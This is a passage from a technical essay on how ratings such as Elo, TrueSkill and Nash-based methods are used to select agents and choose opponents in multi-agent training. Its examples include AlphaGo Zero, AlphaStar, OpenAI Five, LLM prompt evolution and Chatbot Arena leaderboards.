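Many distributions are equilibria, so the method selects the strictest one. It first minimizes the largest gain of any strategy and fixes the ratings of the strategies with that gain. It then repeats this for the remaining strategies until all of them have ratings. Each step is a linear program, and there are at most as many steps as strategies. The final ratings are unique, although several distributions may produce them. Adding a clone of a strategy can't change the ratings, because it only repeats a condition that the equilibrium already had to satisfy.

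In a two-player zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, a strategy's deviation rating is its Nash average minus the value of the game. That value is zero when both players choose from the same pool of agents, so the two ratings are then equal. In the earlier tied example, copying B changed C's score from −2 to −2.33, but it leaves C's deviation rating at −3.

One test of the method used a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they choose the same move. A plain average over opponents ranked rock first, paper second, the game's equilibrium mixture third and scissors last, although no opponent can exploit the mixture. Deviation ratings were equal for all four. When most players in the pool were close to paper, the plain average favoured scissors, but the deviation ratings stayed equal.

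*Deviation Ratings* also applied the method to Livebench, a benchmark with 18 tasks for language models. Two players each chose a model and a third chose the task. Unlike the task player in Nash averaging, the third player earned points for separating the two models, so it had no reason to pick tasks that every model fails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first, each strong on a different task. Deviation ratings therefore remove the bias towards the hardest tasks, but they often still produce no single winner.

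Some evidence on how deviation ratings work as a selection rule comes from an experiment that started with eight random agents per player. The agents were repeatedly rated, the bottom quarter discarded and new random ones added. Progress was measured by how much players could still gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, including strategies outside the pool. Selecting by deviation rating and selecting by plain average both reduced that gain in a zero-sum game, but only deviation rating appears to have reduced it in a game that was not zero-sum. The agents' average payoff fell about equally under both rules. The test used only two small games and random replacements, so it provides little evidence about agents that learn.

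### Prompts meant to sink one model

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* keeps the idea of selecting an equilibrium but changes how to measure evenness. Its affinity entropy first compares strategies by their payoffs and treats identical ones as a group. With exact clones and the setting used in the experiments, it reduces to

$$H = 1 - \sum_g X_g^2$$

where $X_g$ is the total probability on group g. Adding a clone to a group doesn't change $X_g$, so it doesn't change which mixtures count as even. If A has one copy and B has nine, the most even mixtures put half the weight on A, whereas ordinary entropy would put a tenth there.

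For Nash equilibria, the method starts at such a mixture, with players who barely respond to payoffs. It then gradually makes them more responsive and follows their choices until they settle at an equilibrium. A strategy's rating is the gain from switching to it at that equilibrium.

The experiment used 17 language models and 500 prompts. One player chose a prompt, a second chose a model (the "king"), and a third chose a rival model. The first player earned points when one model's answer was clearly better than the other's, and the third player lost a point for choosing the same model as the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged all the answers, including its own. The game has at least 80 equilibria in which no player randomizes. The search also found 128 mixed equilibria, each with different ratings, so the ratings depend heavily on the rule for choosing an equilibrium.

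On the original prompts, the equilibrium ranking differed from Elo's by only one or two places for a few models. Copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top model, did badly were then added. With 250 copies, its Elo rank was well below first, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500. The ranking did not stay fixed when the same procedure was run with ordinary entropy, so the protection came from affinity entropy and not merely from using an equilibrium.

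Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the model that the extra prompts targeted. Language models tend to prefer their own answers, so its first place is poor evidence that it was the best model. But both methods used the same judgments, so the judge's bias doesn't explain why copies lowered its Elo rank without changing its equilibrium rank.

Real duplicates are rarely exact, and no theorem covers near-copies. A further test added up to 1,000 prompts whose payoffs differed from the originals' by random amounts of up to 0.01. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, while Elo became steadily more skewed. However, payoffs in this game run from −1 to 1, so 0.01 is a very small difference. Two wordings of the same question, or two checkpoints from the same training run, could easily differ by more.

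## Choosing which agent survives

A rating affects training only when a rule uses it. The simplest rule keeps a single champion and replaces it only when a new agent beats it. Other rules replace low-rated agents with copies of high-rated ones, or keep a mixture of agents instead of a single champion. These rules can discard different agents from the same pool, and correcting a rating later does not restore a discarded agent.

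### A gate for new champions

In AlphaGo Zero's training, a new checkpoint replaced the champion only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. DeepMind set the threshold above 50% so that checkpoints would rarely be promoted by luck alone. An equally strong checkpoint wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so it has about a one in 50 chance of winning the 221 games needed to replace the champion.

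Most small improvements also fail to clear the margin. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 53% against the champion, a lead of about 21 Elo points, passes only one time in five.

Rejecting a checkpoint did less harm than it seems, because training continued from the newest network either way. The gate determined only which network played the training games, so small gains could add up over several checkpoints until one passed. Wrongly promoting a checkpoint also did limited damage, because each champion played 25,000 games against itself per iteration, while the training data covered the latest 500,000 games.

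A fixed match of 400 games is wasteful when one side is clearly better. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) describes a gate that uses a variable-length match. After each game, the program can recalculate a 95% confidence interval for the challenger's win rate. The challenger takes over once the whole interval lies above 50% and fails once it lies below. If the interval shrinks to less than ten percentage points and still includes 50%, the champion stays. That takes about 400 games between equal players, but six straight wins at the start are enough for a promotion. An equal challenger has a 1 in 64 chance of winning its first six games, and it gets further chances later in the match, so the real error rate is higher than a single 95% test suggests. The paper acknowledges that the confidence level is not exact but considers it good enough for choosing which agent generates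 training games.

Silver and colleagues dropped the gate for AlphaZero, which still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, so strong play in Go evidently doesn't require a gate. The result doesn't show that the gate was useless, because the two programs differed in other ways. For example, only AlphaGo Zero trained on rotated and reflected copies of its positions.

### Elo as fitness in simulated football

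Developers first used population-based training to tune settings that are hard to choose by hand, such as how fast an agent learns. Each agent trains with its own settings, and weak agents periodically copy the networks and some of the settings of stronger ones. The method requires a measure of fitness to tell weak agents from strong ones, such as an Elo rating in a game.

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents this way to play two-a-side football in a physics simulator. Four randomly chosen agents played each match, which ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. The agents learned from their matches by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. After each match, the system updated their Elo ratings, using the average of the two teammates' ratings as the team's rating.

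An agent became eligible for replacement after processing 2 billion frames of play, and again after every further 400 million. The system then drew one other agent at random as a possible parent. A parent had to have processed 400 million frames since its last replacement. If the eligible agent's expected score against the parent, based on the ratings, was below 0.47, the eligible agent received a copy of the parent's network. It also had an equal chance of taking the parent's value or keeping its own for each setting. Each setting then had a 10% chance of changing randomly by about a fifth.

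An expected score of 0.47 corresponds to a gap of 21 Elo points. In chess, where $K$ is often 16 or 32, that would be far too small to act on. Liu and colleagues set $K$ to 0.1 because single results in this game are so random. A win between equal teams then moves a rating by 0.05 points, so a 21-point gap takes hundreds of results to build. The earlier rough calculation gave random swings of 75 points for a $K$ of 32. Here, allowing for the team ratings, it gives about 6 points.

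With such a small $K$, ratings respond slowly when an agent changes, as it does when it receives a new network. The waiting period of 400 million frames is probably long enough for the ratings to catch up. At 20 decisions per second, that many frames would fill more than 440,000 full-length matches, though agents played fewer than that because they learn from stored frames more than once.

Drawing the parent at random slows the spread of a single winner. If one agent leads all the others by more than 21 points, an eligible agent has a 1 in 31 chance of drawing it. A rule that always copied the leader would fill the population with copies of that agent at the first opportunity.

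Selection by Elo changed the weights of the agents' rewards. Besides rewards for goals, agents received small rewards for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. These rewards help a beginner, but an agent that weights them too heavily just chases the ball. Selection quickly reduced the relative weight of the reward for moving towards the ball. It first cut the penalty for conceding a goal to almost nothing and later raised it again, so agents learned to attack before they learned to defend. Nobody had to choose these weights, because agents with better ones won more matches and became parents more often. Long passes also became much more common, although learning within each agent presumably contributed to that.

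Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging as well as Elo to compare their training methods. For their main comparison, they played a million matches between ten teams from earlier, varied training runs and applied Nash averaging to the results. It gave weight to three of the teams, here called X, Y and Z.

| Result | Share won or drawn by the first team |
|---|---|
| X against Y | 59.7% |
| Y against Z | 71.1% |
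| Z against X | 65.3% |

These shares count draws in favour of the first team, so they don't prove a cycle on their own. But Nash averaging, applied to a matrix of results, gave weight to all three teams, as it does when there is a cycle. Elo put Y first at 1084, Z second at 1069 and X fifth at 1016. Those ratings predict that Y would score 60% against X (the paper gives 62%), but X won or drew 60% of their matches.

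Liu and colleagues then tested everything they trained against these three fixed teams. They also held a tournament between the best teams from five differently trained populations and rated them by Elo. The winning agent had mixed results against the three fixed opponents. They conclude that their training populations were less diverse than the set of test opponents.

If X had been an agent with the same ratings in one of those populations, the replacement rule would have overwritten it, because its expected score was about 0.40 against Y and 0.43 against Z, both below 0.47.

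### A selection run on four agents

The following run illustrates how such a loss happens, using the pool from the section on duplicates and agents that don't learn. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, and the pool contains two copies of C. In each round, every pair plays equally often until the Elo ratings settle. The rule then replaces the lowest-rated agent with a copy of the highest-rated one. The numbers in brackets are expected wins when each pair plays one game.

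| Round | Pool | Highest | Lowest | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, C | B (1.99) | A (1.01) | B, B, C, C |
| 2 | B, B, C, C | B (2.48) | C (0.52) | B, B, B, C |
| 3 | B, B, B, C | B (1.99) | C (0.03) | B, B, B, B |

After three rounds, B is the champion, although A beat it 99% of the time. Every decision followed the ratings, and no result was unlucky.

As before, the second C raised B's rating and lowered A's. But A was the only agent that could beat B. After the rule removed A in the first round, B faced only copies of itself and agents that it beat, so it became the champion. Duplicating a different agent at the start would have produced a different champion.

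The four remaining copies of B all have the same rating, and their results against one another don't suggest any weakness. If the developer had saved the original A and put it back, it would have risen immediately to the top rating, and its copies would in turn have replaced the Bs, leaving a pool of As that C could beat.

The football rule would not have reliably kept A in the pool. If A became eligible first, it would become a copy of whichever agent it drew, because its expected score is 0.37 against C and 0.26 against B. If a C became eligible first and drew B, the pool would change to A, B, B, C. A would then have two opponents it could beat, so it would rise to the top and eventually take over. The winner would therefore depend on which agent became eligible first. Real agents keep learning between replacements, so a copy of B might learn to withstand A's style, but only if the pool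 still contained an agent that played like A to practise against.

Under Nash averaging, all four agents score zero, so the scores provide no basis for removing A or for copying any agent. The developer must either leave the pool alone or break the tie in some other way. Removing an agent with the lowest equilibrium weight does no harm here, because each C has half the weight of A or B and the other C is a duplicate. Removing an agent at random is worse, because one time in four it removes A. Nash averaging then gives all the weight to B, since no remaining agent beats it.

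### Passing the same gate forever

A gate is no safer if it tests newcomers only against the latest champion. If B is champion, A replaces it, C replaces A, and then B replaces C. The three Go programs described earlier could replace one another in the same way. Each promotion looks like a gain of about 800 Elo points, so the gains add up to about 2,400 points per cycle, even though the cycle ends with the same agent it started with.

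Yin and colleagues note that standard self-play can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium in games with cycles, however many rounds it runs.

If A, B and C beat one another in a cycle, they can keep replacing one another as champion. Testing new agents against all former champions prevents this when each of the three has been champion once, because each averages 50% against the group and fails a 55% gate. But if C has been champion twice and counts twice, B, which beats C, averages 62% and passes. A gate against the Nash mixture of former champions avoids this problem. None of the three scores above zero against that mixture, however often each one appears, while a new agent that beats all of them still passes.

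### AlphaStar's mixture

DeepMind used a Nash mixture to choose its final agents for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies on a partly hidden map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the version that beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each in December 2018.

Training started with agents that imitated human games. These entered a league, where they learned by playing one another for 14 days. At each iteration, the system branched new agents from existing ones and froze the originals, so old agents stayed available as opponents. It also gave agents different goals. One might train to beat a particular rival, another to beat a range of rivals while building more of a certain unit. (It also adjusted who played whom.)

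In the last step, DeepMind computed the Nash distribution of the league and drew the final agents from it without replacement. The same agent could not come up twice, so a professional who found a weakness in one game could not count on finding it again in the next.

Drawing agents without replacement makes an equilibrium mixture less safe, because an opponent can rule out the agents already played. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who had seen rock and paper would know that scissors came next. This hardly matters against a human who doesn't know which agents are in the league, but a rival developer with access to them could prepare for the ones still to come.

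The Nash distribution usually gave most weight to the newest agents, which DeepMind takes as a sign of continual progress against all earlier ones. This is ambiguous evidence, because the newest agents had trained against frozen opponents that could not adapt to them. Several agents had weight, which means that no single agent tended to beat all the others.

The ten wins also do not show that the mixture was better than a champion would have been, because the highest-rated agent never played the same professionals on its own. Keeping a mixture does avoid the problem in the four-agent run, where choosing a champion meant discarding the agent that beat it. However, a developer then has to store and run many agents instead of one.

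### When language models write the candidates

More recent systems apply similar rules to candidates written by language models. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write game-playing programs in Python and tests them on a wrestling game in which two balls try to push each other out of a ring.

The main pool starts with a program that moves at random. The language model reads a description of the game and writes a first candidate, which plays against programs from the pool. A model then studies the match records, finds mistakes in the code and suggests changes. The system repeats the rewriting until the candidate wins 60% of its matches against the pool, then admits it with an initial rating such as 1200. Programs in the pool keep playing one another, and the three with the highest Elo ratings serve as examples for the next candidate.

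The system therefore combines a gate with selection by Elo. Admitted programs stay in the pool, but only three can have descendants, so a program like A in the four-agent run could remain there indefinitely without influencing anything.

The gate's difficulty depends on the opponents. Lv and colleagues choose them with a formula that weights each program by $e^R$, where $R$ is its rating. With ordinary Elo ratings, a program rated ten points above another would be about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. Unless the code rescales the ratings first, the gate mostly tests candidates against the few highest-rated programs, and successive candidates could keep passing it by beating one another in a cycle.

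Luck is a bigger problem. The paper's experiments measure win rates over ten matches. If the gate does the same, a candidate only as good as its opponents wins seven or more about one time in six. Under the paper's formula, which subtracts losses from wins, reaching 60% takes eight wins, which an equal candidate gets one time in 18. The language model can also keep revising until a version passes, so a useless revision has a good chance of getting through eventually.

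After 20 improvements, newer programs had higher Elo ratings than older ones, partly because each program had to beat the pool to enter it. Results against the random program are better evidence of progress. The language model's first attempt scored only 0.47 against the random program in a worked example, while the final program won every recorded match against it and against three programs made by simpler prompting methods.

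*Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) applies Elo to prompts, the written instructions given to a model. It starts with ten prompts, each rated 1000. The system pairs them at random and uses both prompts in a pair on the same task. Two language-model debaters argue for three rounds about which answer is better, a judge picks the winner, and the winning prompt takes Elo points from the loser. A model then writes a child prompt that combines the strengths of both, drawing more on the winner. A model also tries to improve some of the child prompts, picked at random, by adding, rewriting, removing or reordering instructions.

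A quota of places in the next generation goes to children. The prompts with the highest ratings take the remaining places, whatever their age. Nair and colleagues added the quota because new prompts need many matches to get an accurate rating and would otherwise struggle against established ones.

A quota can't make the ratings accurate, though. Each prompt takes part in one debate per generation, and the experiments ran for five generations, so each rating is based on at most five results. Child prompts also all start at 1000, so Elo can't rank the new ones against each other.

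Nair and colleagues report that both the average and the highest rating rose over the generations and take this as a sign of better prompts. But the ratings would have risen even if a coin toss had decided every debate. With a $K$ of 32, the first round leaves five winners at 1016 and five losers at 984. If the winners and five new children rated 1000 go on to the next generation, the average rises from 1000 to 1008.

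Accuracy on tasks with known answers is a better test. On customer-service conversations, the best prompts reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for plain use of the same model and 77.3% for the strongest rival method. On navigation puzzles, the two methods performed equally well.

The whole procedure seems useful, but it is unclear how much Elo contributed. The correlation with accuracy was 0.137 for average Elo and 0.156 for the highest Elo. Both correlations are statistically significant, but ratings account for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Replacing the debate with a single judgment lowered accuracy to 74.1%, so careful comparison mattered. Nair and colleagues do not report a version that kept the debates and rewriting but chose survivors at random, which would have shown what selection by Elo added.

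### Luck at the top of the table

When someone picks the highest of many noisy ratings, as in the prompt example, that rating is usually too high, because the winner tends to be both good and lucky.

Suppose a group of equally strong agents each play $n$ games against opponents of their own strength. Luck gives each measured Elo rating a standard deviation of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. The table shows how far the top-rated agent's measured rating exceeds its true rating on average.

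| Number of agents | 100 games each | 400 games each | 3,000 games each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 53 | 27 | 10 |
| 27 | 69 | 35 | 13 |
| 100 | 87 | 44 | 16 |

More games shrink the error, while more candidates increase it, though slowly.

Agents usually differ in strength, and then picking the top one is still worthwhile. If true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and luck adds one of $\sigma$, and both follow a bell curve, the share of the leader's apparent advantage that is real is on average

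$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If the true ratings of ten agents have a standard deviation of 35 points, and the measurement errors do too, the agent with the highest measured rating will on average appear about 76 points above the mean but really be only about 38 above it. A developer who picks that agent has chosen well but overestimates it by about 38 points.

Fresh games correct this, because luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. AlphaGo Zero's gate had this advantage, since a champion promoted by luck had to play a new match against each later checkpoint to keep its place. An Elo rating, by contrast, keeps some of an agent's early luck until later results correct it.

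Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that this kind of selection distorted the ratings on Chatbot Arena. They found that a few companies could privately test many unreleased variants there and publish only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. To show that luck plays a part, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which received different scores.

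The organization behind the site replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that any company may submit models for testing, and that the process isn't unfair just because one company submits more than another. It defended withholding scores for unreleased models on the grounds that the public can't try them. It rejected the paper's simulations, arguing that the best of several different models may simply be better.

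Both sides have a point. By the calculation above, if 27 variants were identical and each received 3,000 votes, publishing the highest-scoring one would add about 13 points by luck. If their true ratings varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 42 points above average, and 38 of those points would reflect a higher true rating. Luck matters most when variants are nearly the same or have few votes. A site could remove the effect of luck by scoring a released model only on votes cast after the company chose it. A company that tested 27 variants would still have an advantage over one that tested a single model, but only because it had found a variant that voters prefer.

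## Choosing opponents by rating

After a selection rule decides which agents survive, a matchmaking rule decides which opponents they learn from. Matchmaking is also a form of selection, because a weakness lowers an agent's results only when an opponent exploits it. For example, an agent that always plays rock wins every game against opponents that always play scissors, so training does not push it to change. It starts losing games once it also faces opponents that play paper.

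### Opponents of similar strength

Xbox Live used TrueSkill to arrange matches as well as to rank players. To find close games, TrueSkill scores a possible match by how likely it is to end in a draw, compared with a match between two players of equal and exactly known skill. As the draw margin shrinks towards zero, this ratio becomes

$$q = \sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{c^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2c^2}\right)$$

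where $c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$, as in the rating update. This is TrueSkill's match quality, and its maximum is 1.

Two players whose skills are known accurately and differ by 4.2 points have a match quality of 0.78. Two newcomers have a match quality of 0.45, even though their means are equal, because their true skills could be far apart. A newcomer and a veteran with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 1 have a match quality of 0.57, so match quality is higher when newcomers play established players of average skill than when they play each other.

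Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used Elo in a similar way to train agents for Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooter Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams of two each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Thirty agents trained together on randomly generated maps.

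Elo rates individuals, so Jaderberg and colleagues defined a team's rating as the sum of its members' ratings and put the two teams' sums into Elo's usual formula. Liu and colleagues used the average for their football agents, which changes what a rating point means. If two copies of one agent play two copies of another rated 100 points lower, the sums differ by 200 points, which gives the stronger team a 76% chance of winning. The averages differ by 100 points, which gives it a 64% chance. Like TrueSkill, both methods assume that a player's contribution doesn't depend on its partner.

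To set up a training game, the system drew one agent at random and then three others, giving each candidate a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(P - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{6}$$

where $P$ is the first agent's chance of beating the candidate, according to their Elo ratings. An evenly matched candidate has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.32 when $P$ is 75% and to about 0.01 when it is 99%. The system then split the four agents into teams at random, so the formula chose teammates as well as opponents.

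Jaderberg and colleagues wanted the outcome of each game to be uncertain enough to teach the agents something. If an agent wins 99 games out of 100, its good and bad decisions nearly all end in the same result, so there is little to tell them apart. One can measure this by the variance of the result, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a 99% favourite. The same quantity measures how much a game reveals about a rating gap in log-odds. One even game is worth about 25 games with a 99% favourite. (The Capture the Flag agents also received rewards for events such as picking up a flag, so they could learn something even from a one-sided game.)

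After training, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of experienced human players. But after six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional games testers won consistently by studying the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games. Training games also used randomly chosen maps, so presumably no opponent could benefit from learning an agent's routes, and predictable routes did the agents little harm.

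It is unclear how much the matchmaking contributed. Jaderberg and colleagues compared the full system with four reduced versions, but none of them kept the population while drawing opponents at random.

Matching by rating also goes wrong when there is a cycle. In the earlier pool, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 99% win rate, all three agents have the same Elo rating. The Capture the Flag formula would give every pairing the full weight of 1, as if the games were even. With the true win rates, each weight would be 0.01.

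### Past versions

OpenAI Five, which learned the five-a-side strategy game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). An agent that plays only its immediate predecessor needs just the few strategies that beat that predecessor, and can forget how to handle other strategies. Berner and colleagues call this "strategy collapse".

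Each past version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$. The system chose it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

Every ten iterations, the current agent joined the list of past versions with a score equal to the highest one there. If a past version won a game, its score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the past version's score changed to

$$q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions and $\eta$ is 0.01.

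Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often the system chooses each version. Suppose the current agent beats version $i$ with probability $w_i$. In an average game against past versions, $q_i$ then falls by

$$p_i \times w_i \times \frac{\eta}{N p_i} = \frac{\eta\, w_i}{N}$$

The $p_i$ cancels, so how fast a version's score falls depends on the agent's win rate against it, not on how often they play. With 100 past versions, after about 14,000 games, a version that always loses would be half as likely to be chosen as one that wins half its games.

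When the agent was improving quickly, the scores of its old versions fell so low that it rarely played them. When its progress slowed, it played a much wider range of past versions.

Because the scores can't rise, the rule gives only limited protection against forgetting. If the agent can no longer beat an old version, that version's score stops falling, but its share of games grows only as other scores fall. The rule therefore probably works better for opponents that the agent has always found difficult than for those it once beat easily.

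OpenAI measured OpenAI Five's progress separately from choosing its training opponents. Dedicated computers played the latest version against a pool of reference agents and calculated its TrueSkill rating. The final pool contained 83 agents, from one that moved at random, rated 0, to the version that beat the Dota 2 world champions, rated 254. Most came from OpenAI Five's training history. The reference agents' ratings stayed fixed during these tests, so an improving agent could raise its rating without lowering theirs.

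Where possible, the system avoided reference agents rated more than ten points away, since one-sided games give little information about skill. It recorded a rating after 750 games, or about every two hours. Berner and colleagues write that a gap of 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. With their settings, TrueSkill's formula gives 92% for that gap when both skills are known exactly, and about 79% if one rating is as uncertain as a newcomer's. Such uncertainty may explain why their figure is lower than 92%.

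The scale also favoured newer versions. Dota 2's rules changed during the ten months of training, and OpenAI updated old versions to play the current game. Only the newest version had trained under the current rules, so part of its lead could reflect familiarity with them.

Past versions all descend from one agent, so they may all lack the same styles of play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against past versions of itself, a league of fixed size and a set of deliberately flawed players. The design of the flawed players draws on poker experts' knowledge. Some bet too aggressively and others too cautiously. A flawed player would have a low rating, but it gives the agent practice at exploiting mistakes that strong opponents don't make.

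### Hard opponents

In the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind published later in 2019, the choice of opponent depended on measured win rates. Zhang and colleagues give the rule, called prioritized fictitious self-play. If the agent in training beats opponent $j$ with probability $x_j$, it meets that opponent with probability

$$\frac{f(x_j)}{\sum_k f(x_k)}$$

AlphaStar used two weighting functions. The function $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, with $p > 0$, favours opponents that the agent seldom beats. The function $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which is again the variance of the result, favours even matches. Here are the shares for three opponents with $p = 2$.

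| Agent's win rate | Share under $(1-x)^2$ | Share under $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

The first function keeps the agent playing the opponents it does worst against, so a weak agent may spend most of its time losing to opponents that are far too strong. The second gives such opponents little weight, and none if the agent never beats them. Both functions distinguish a cycle from an even match, because they use the results between the two agents concerned. But duplicates still affect them. Under the first function, a second copy of the hardest opponent in the table would raise that style's share of games from 71% to 83%.

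A developer can also use Elo ratings to choose strong opponents more often. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (Huynh, Cao and Wu, 2024) does this for a bomb-laying game between teams of two. It weights each opponent by $e^E$, where $E$ is the opponent's expected score against the agent in training. In the paper's example, an agent rated 986 meets opponents rated 1020, 1010 and 920 in 35%, 35% and 30% of its games.

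This is close to choosing at random. Expected scores range only from 0 to 1, so even an opponent certain to win is at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one certain to lose. PolicyEvolve's formula, described in the previous section, has the opposite problem: it puts the rating itself in the exponent, so a ten-point lead is decisive.

The Pommerman agent was trained in a population of five learning agents and three simple programs. It won 88% to 96% of its games against two of the best learning agents from a 2018 competition, but 2% to 30% against six rivals that searched ahead or communicated with their teammates. The training population contained no such opponents, which may explain the losses, though searching and communicating may also be advantages too large for different training to overcome.

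### Agents trained to find weaknesses

Prioritized sampling can only choose among existing opponents. AlphaStar also trained new ones to find weaknesses. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes AlphaStar's three kinds of agent. The main agents trained mostly against their own past versions, using prioritized sampling. Main exploiters trained only against the latest main agent. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league, including past agents.

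An exploiter doesn't have to be good in general. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), which adapts AlphaStar's methods, exploiters went back to imitating human play once they won more than 70% of their games or reached a limit on training steps. After restarting, they could quickly become competitive with the main agents, which never restarted. *TStarBot-X* also tried restarting exploiters from earlier ones that won 20% to 50% of their games against the main agent, preferring the one closest to 50%.

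*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes how an exploiter in this kind of training adds a copy of itself to the population. The main agent then keeps facing that copy until it learns to fix the weakness the exploiter found.

Elo could easily hide such an opponent. Suppose an exploiter beats the main agent in 70% of their games but loses to almost everyone else. Its rating will be low and might predict that the main agent wins 90% of their games. The Capture the Flag formula would give the exploiter a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.49 if it used the true win rate. AlphaStar's sampling rule, however, would give the exploiter a high priority because the main agent rarely beats it.

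### Equilibrium opponents

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose opponents with the equilibrium calculation behind Nash averaging. The procedure starts with a small pool of agents and plays every pair to fill in the win matrix. It then computes a Nash equilibrium mixture and trains a new agent to beat opponents drawn from it. This training process is called the "oracle" because it finds a strong response to the mixture. The new agent joins the pool and plays every existing member, and the cycle repeats.

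In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the equilibrium is rock and the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is an even mixture, so training doesn't return to rock as it would if it used only the latest version as the opponent.

PSRO requires many more results than a rating does. The hundredth agent has to play 99 others, which takes 39,600 games at 400 per pair. The equilibrium can also put all its weight on one opponent, as in the pool where a newcomer beats 99 others 51% of the time. A new agent that trained only against the newcomer could lose to many of the other 99, and those losses would appear in the win matrix only after the agent had finished training. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* contrasts PSRO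 with league training, where the main agent tries to beat everyone in the population, not just a subset chosen by game theory.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* proposed a variation called the rectified Nash rule. Each agent with positive equilibrium weight produces a new agent, which trains only against the members of the mixture that its parent beats or ties. A descendant of rock would train against rock and scissors but not paper. The rule is meant to build a varied pool by improving each agent's strengths and ignoring its weaknesses.

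Because the rule ignores weaknesses, it is a poor way to train a single champion, and it can miss better agents. Suppose a possible fourth agent would win 70% of its games against each of rock, paper and scissors. A descendant of rock trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Rock scores 75% against that mixture, counting draws as half, while the fourth agent scores only 70%, so training would not favor the fourth agent. The same applies to descendants of paper and scissors. Ordinary PSRO trains against the full equilibrium mixture, where rock scores 50% and the fourth agent 70%, so it would find the fourth agent.

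The table compares the rules for a rock-player in a pool of rock, paper and scissors. The first three rows leave out the rock-player's games against itself.

| Rule | Rock's opponents | Data required for 100 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Similar Elo ratings | Paper and scissors equally | 100 ratings, plus the learner's |
| OpenAI Five's quality scores | Mostly paper, eventually | 100 scores |
| AlphaStar's $(1-x)^2$ | Only paper | 100 win rates |
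| PSRO | Rock, paper and scissors equally | 4,950 win rates |
| Rectified Nash | Rock and scissors equally | 4,950 win rates |

OpenAI Five's and AlphaStar's rules for choosing opponents use only results that involve the agent being trained, so they need much less computation than an equilibrium. They can still detect cycles, but not whether two opponents are copies of each other, which requires comparing those opponents' results. Under PSRO, copying an opponent doesn't give its style more training games.

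### How the schedule changes the ratings

Ratings influence the schedule, and the schedule influences the ratings in turn. If rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often, Elo rates them equally. Suppose instead that rock plays scissors twice as often as either plays paper. For every four games, rock wins two against scissors and loses one to paper. Put paper at zero, rock at $x$ and scissors at $-x$, in log-odds. Elo settles when rock's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

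$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-2x}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} = 2$$

The solution is $x \approx 0.42$, which puts rock about 73 Elo points above paper and scissors about 73 points below paper. Elo now gives rock a 60% chance of beating paper, even though paper wins every time. Rock has the highest rating because the schedule included extra games between rock and scissors, which rock always wins.

Hamilton and colleagues prove their general result about schedules with a more extreme case, in which the pairings connect all the agents but never form a loop. Elo can then fit any set of results exactly. In the cycle with 99% win rates, suppose A plays B and B plays C, but A and C never meet. A ends up about 800 points above B and 1,600 above C, although C would beat A 99% of the time. Which agent ranks first depends only on which pairing is left out.

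They add that ratings may not converge if the matchmaker keeps adjusting the schedule to the current ratings. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose a developer starts with ratings of +73 for rock, 0 for paper and −73 for scissors, and schedules new games with a one-against-one version of the Capture the Flag formula. Rock and scissors are furthest apart in rating, so they play each other only about two thirds as often as either plays paper. In ratings fitted to the new games, rock is about 51 points below paper and scissors about 51 above, so the order has reversed even though none of the players has changed.

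### Scheduling matches to measure agents

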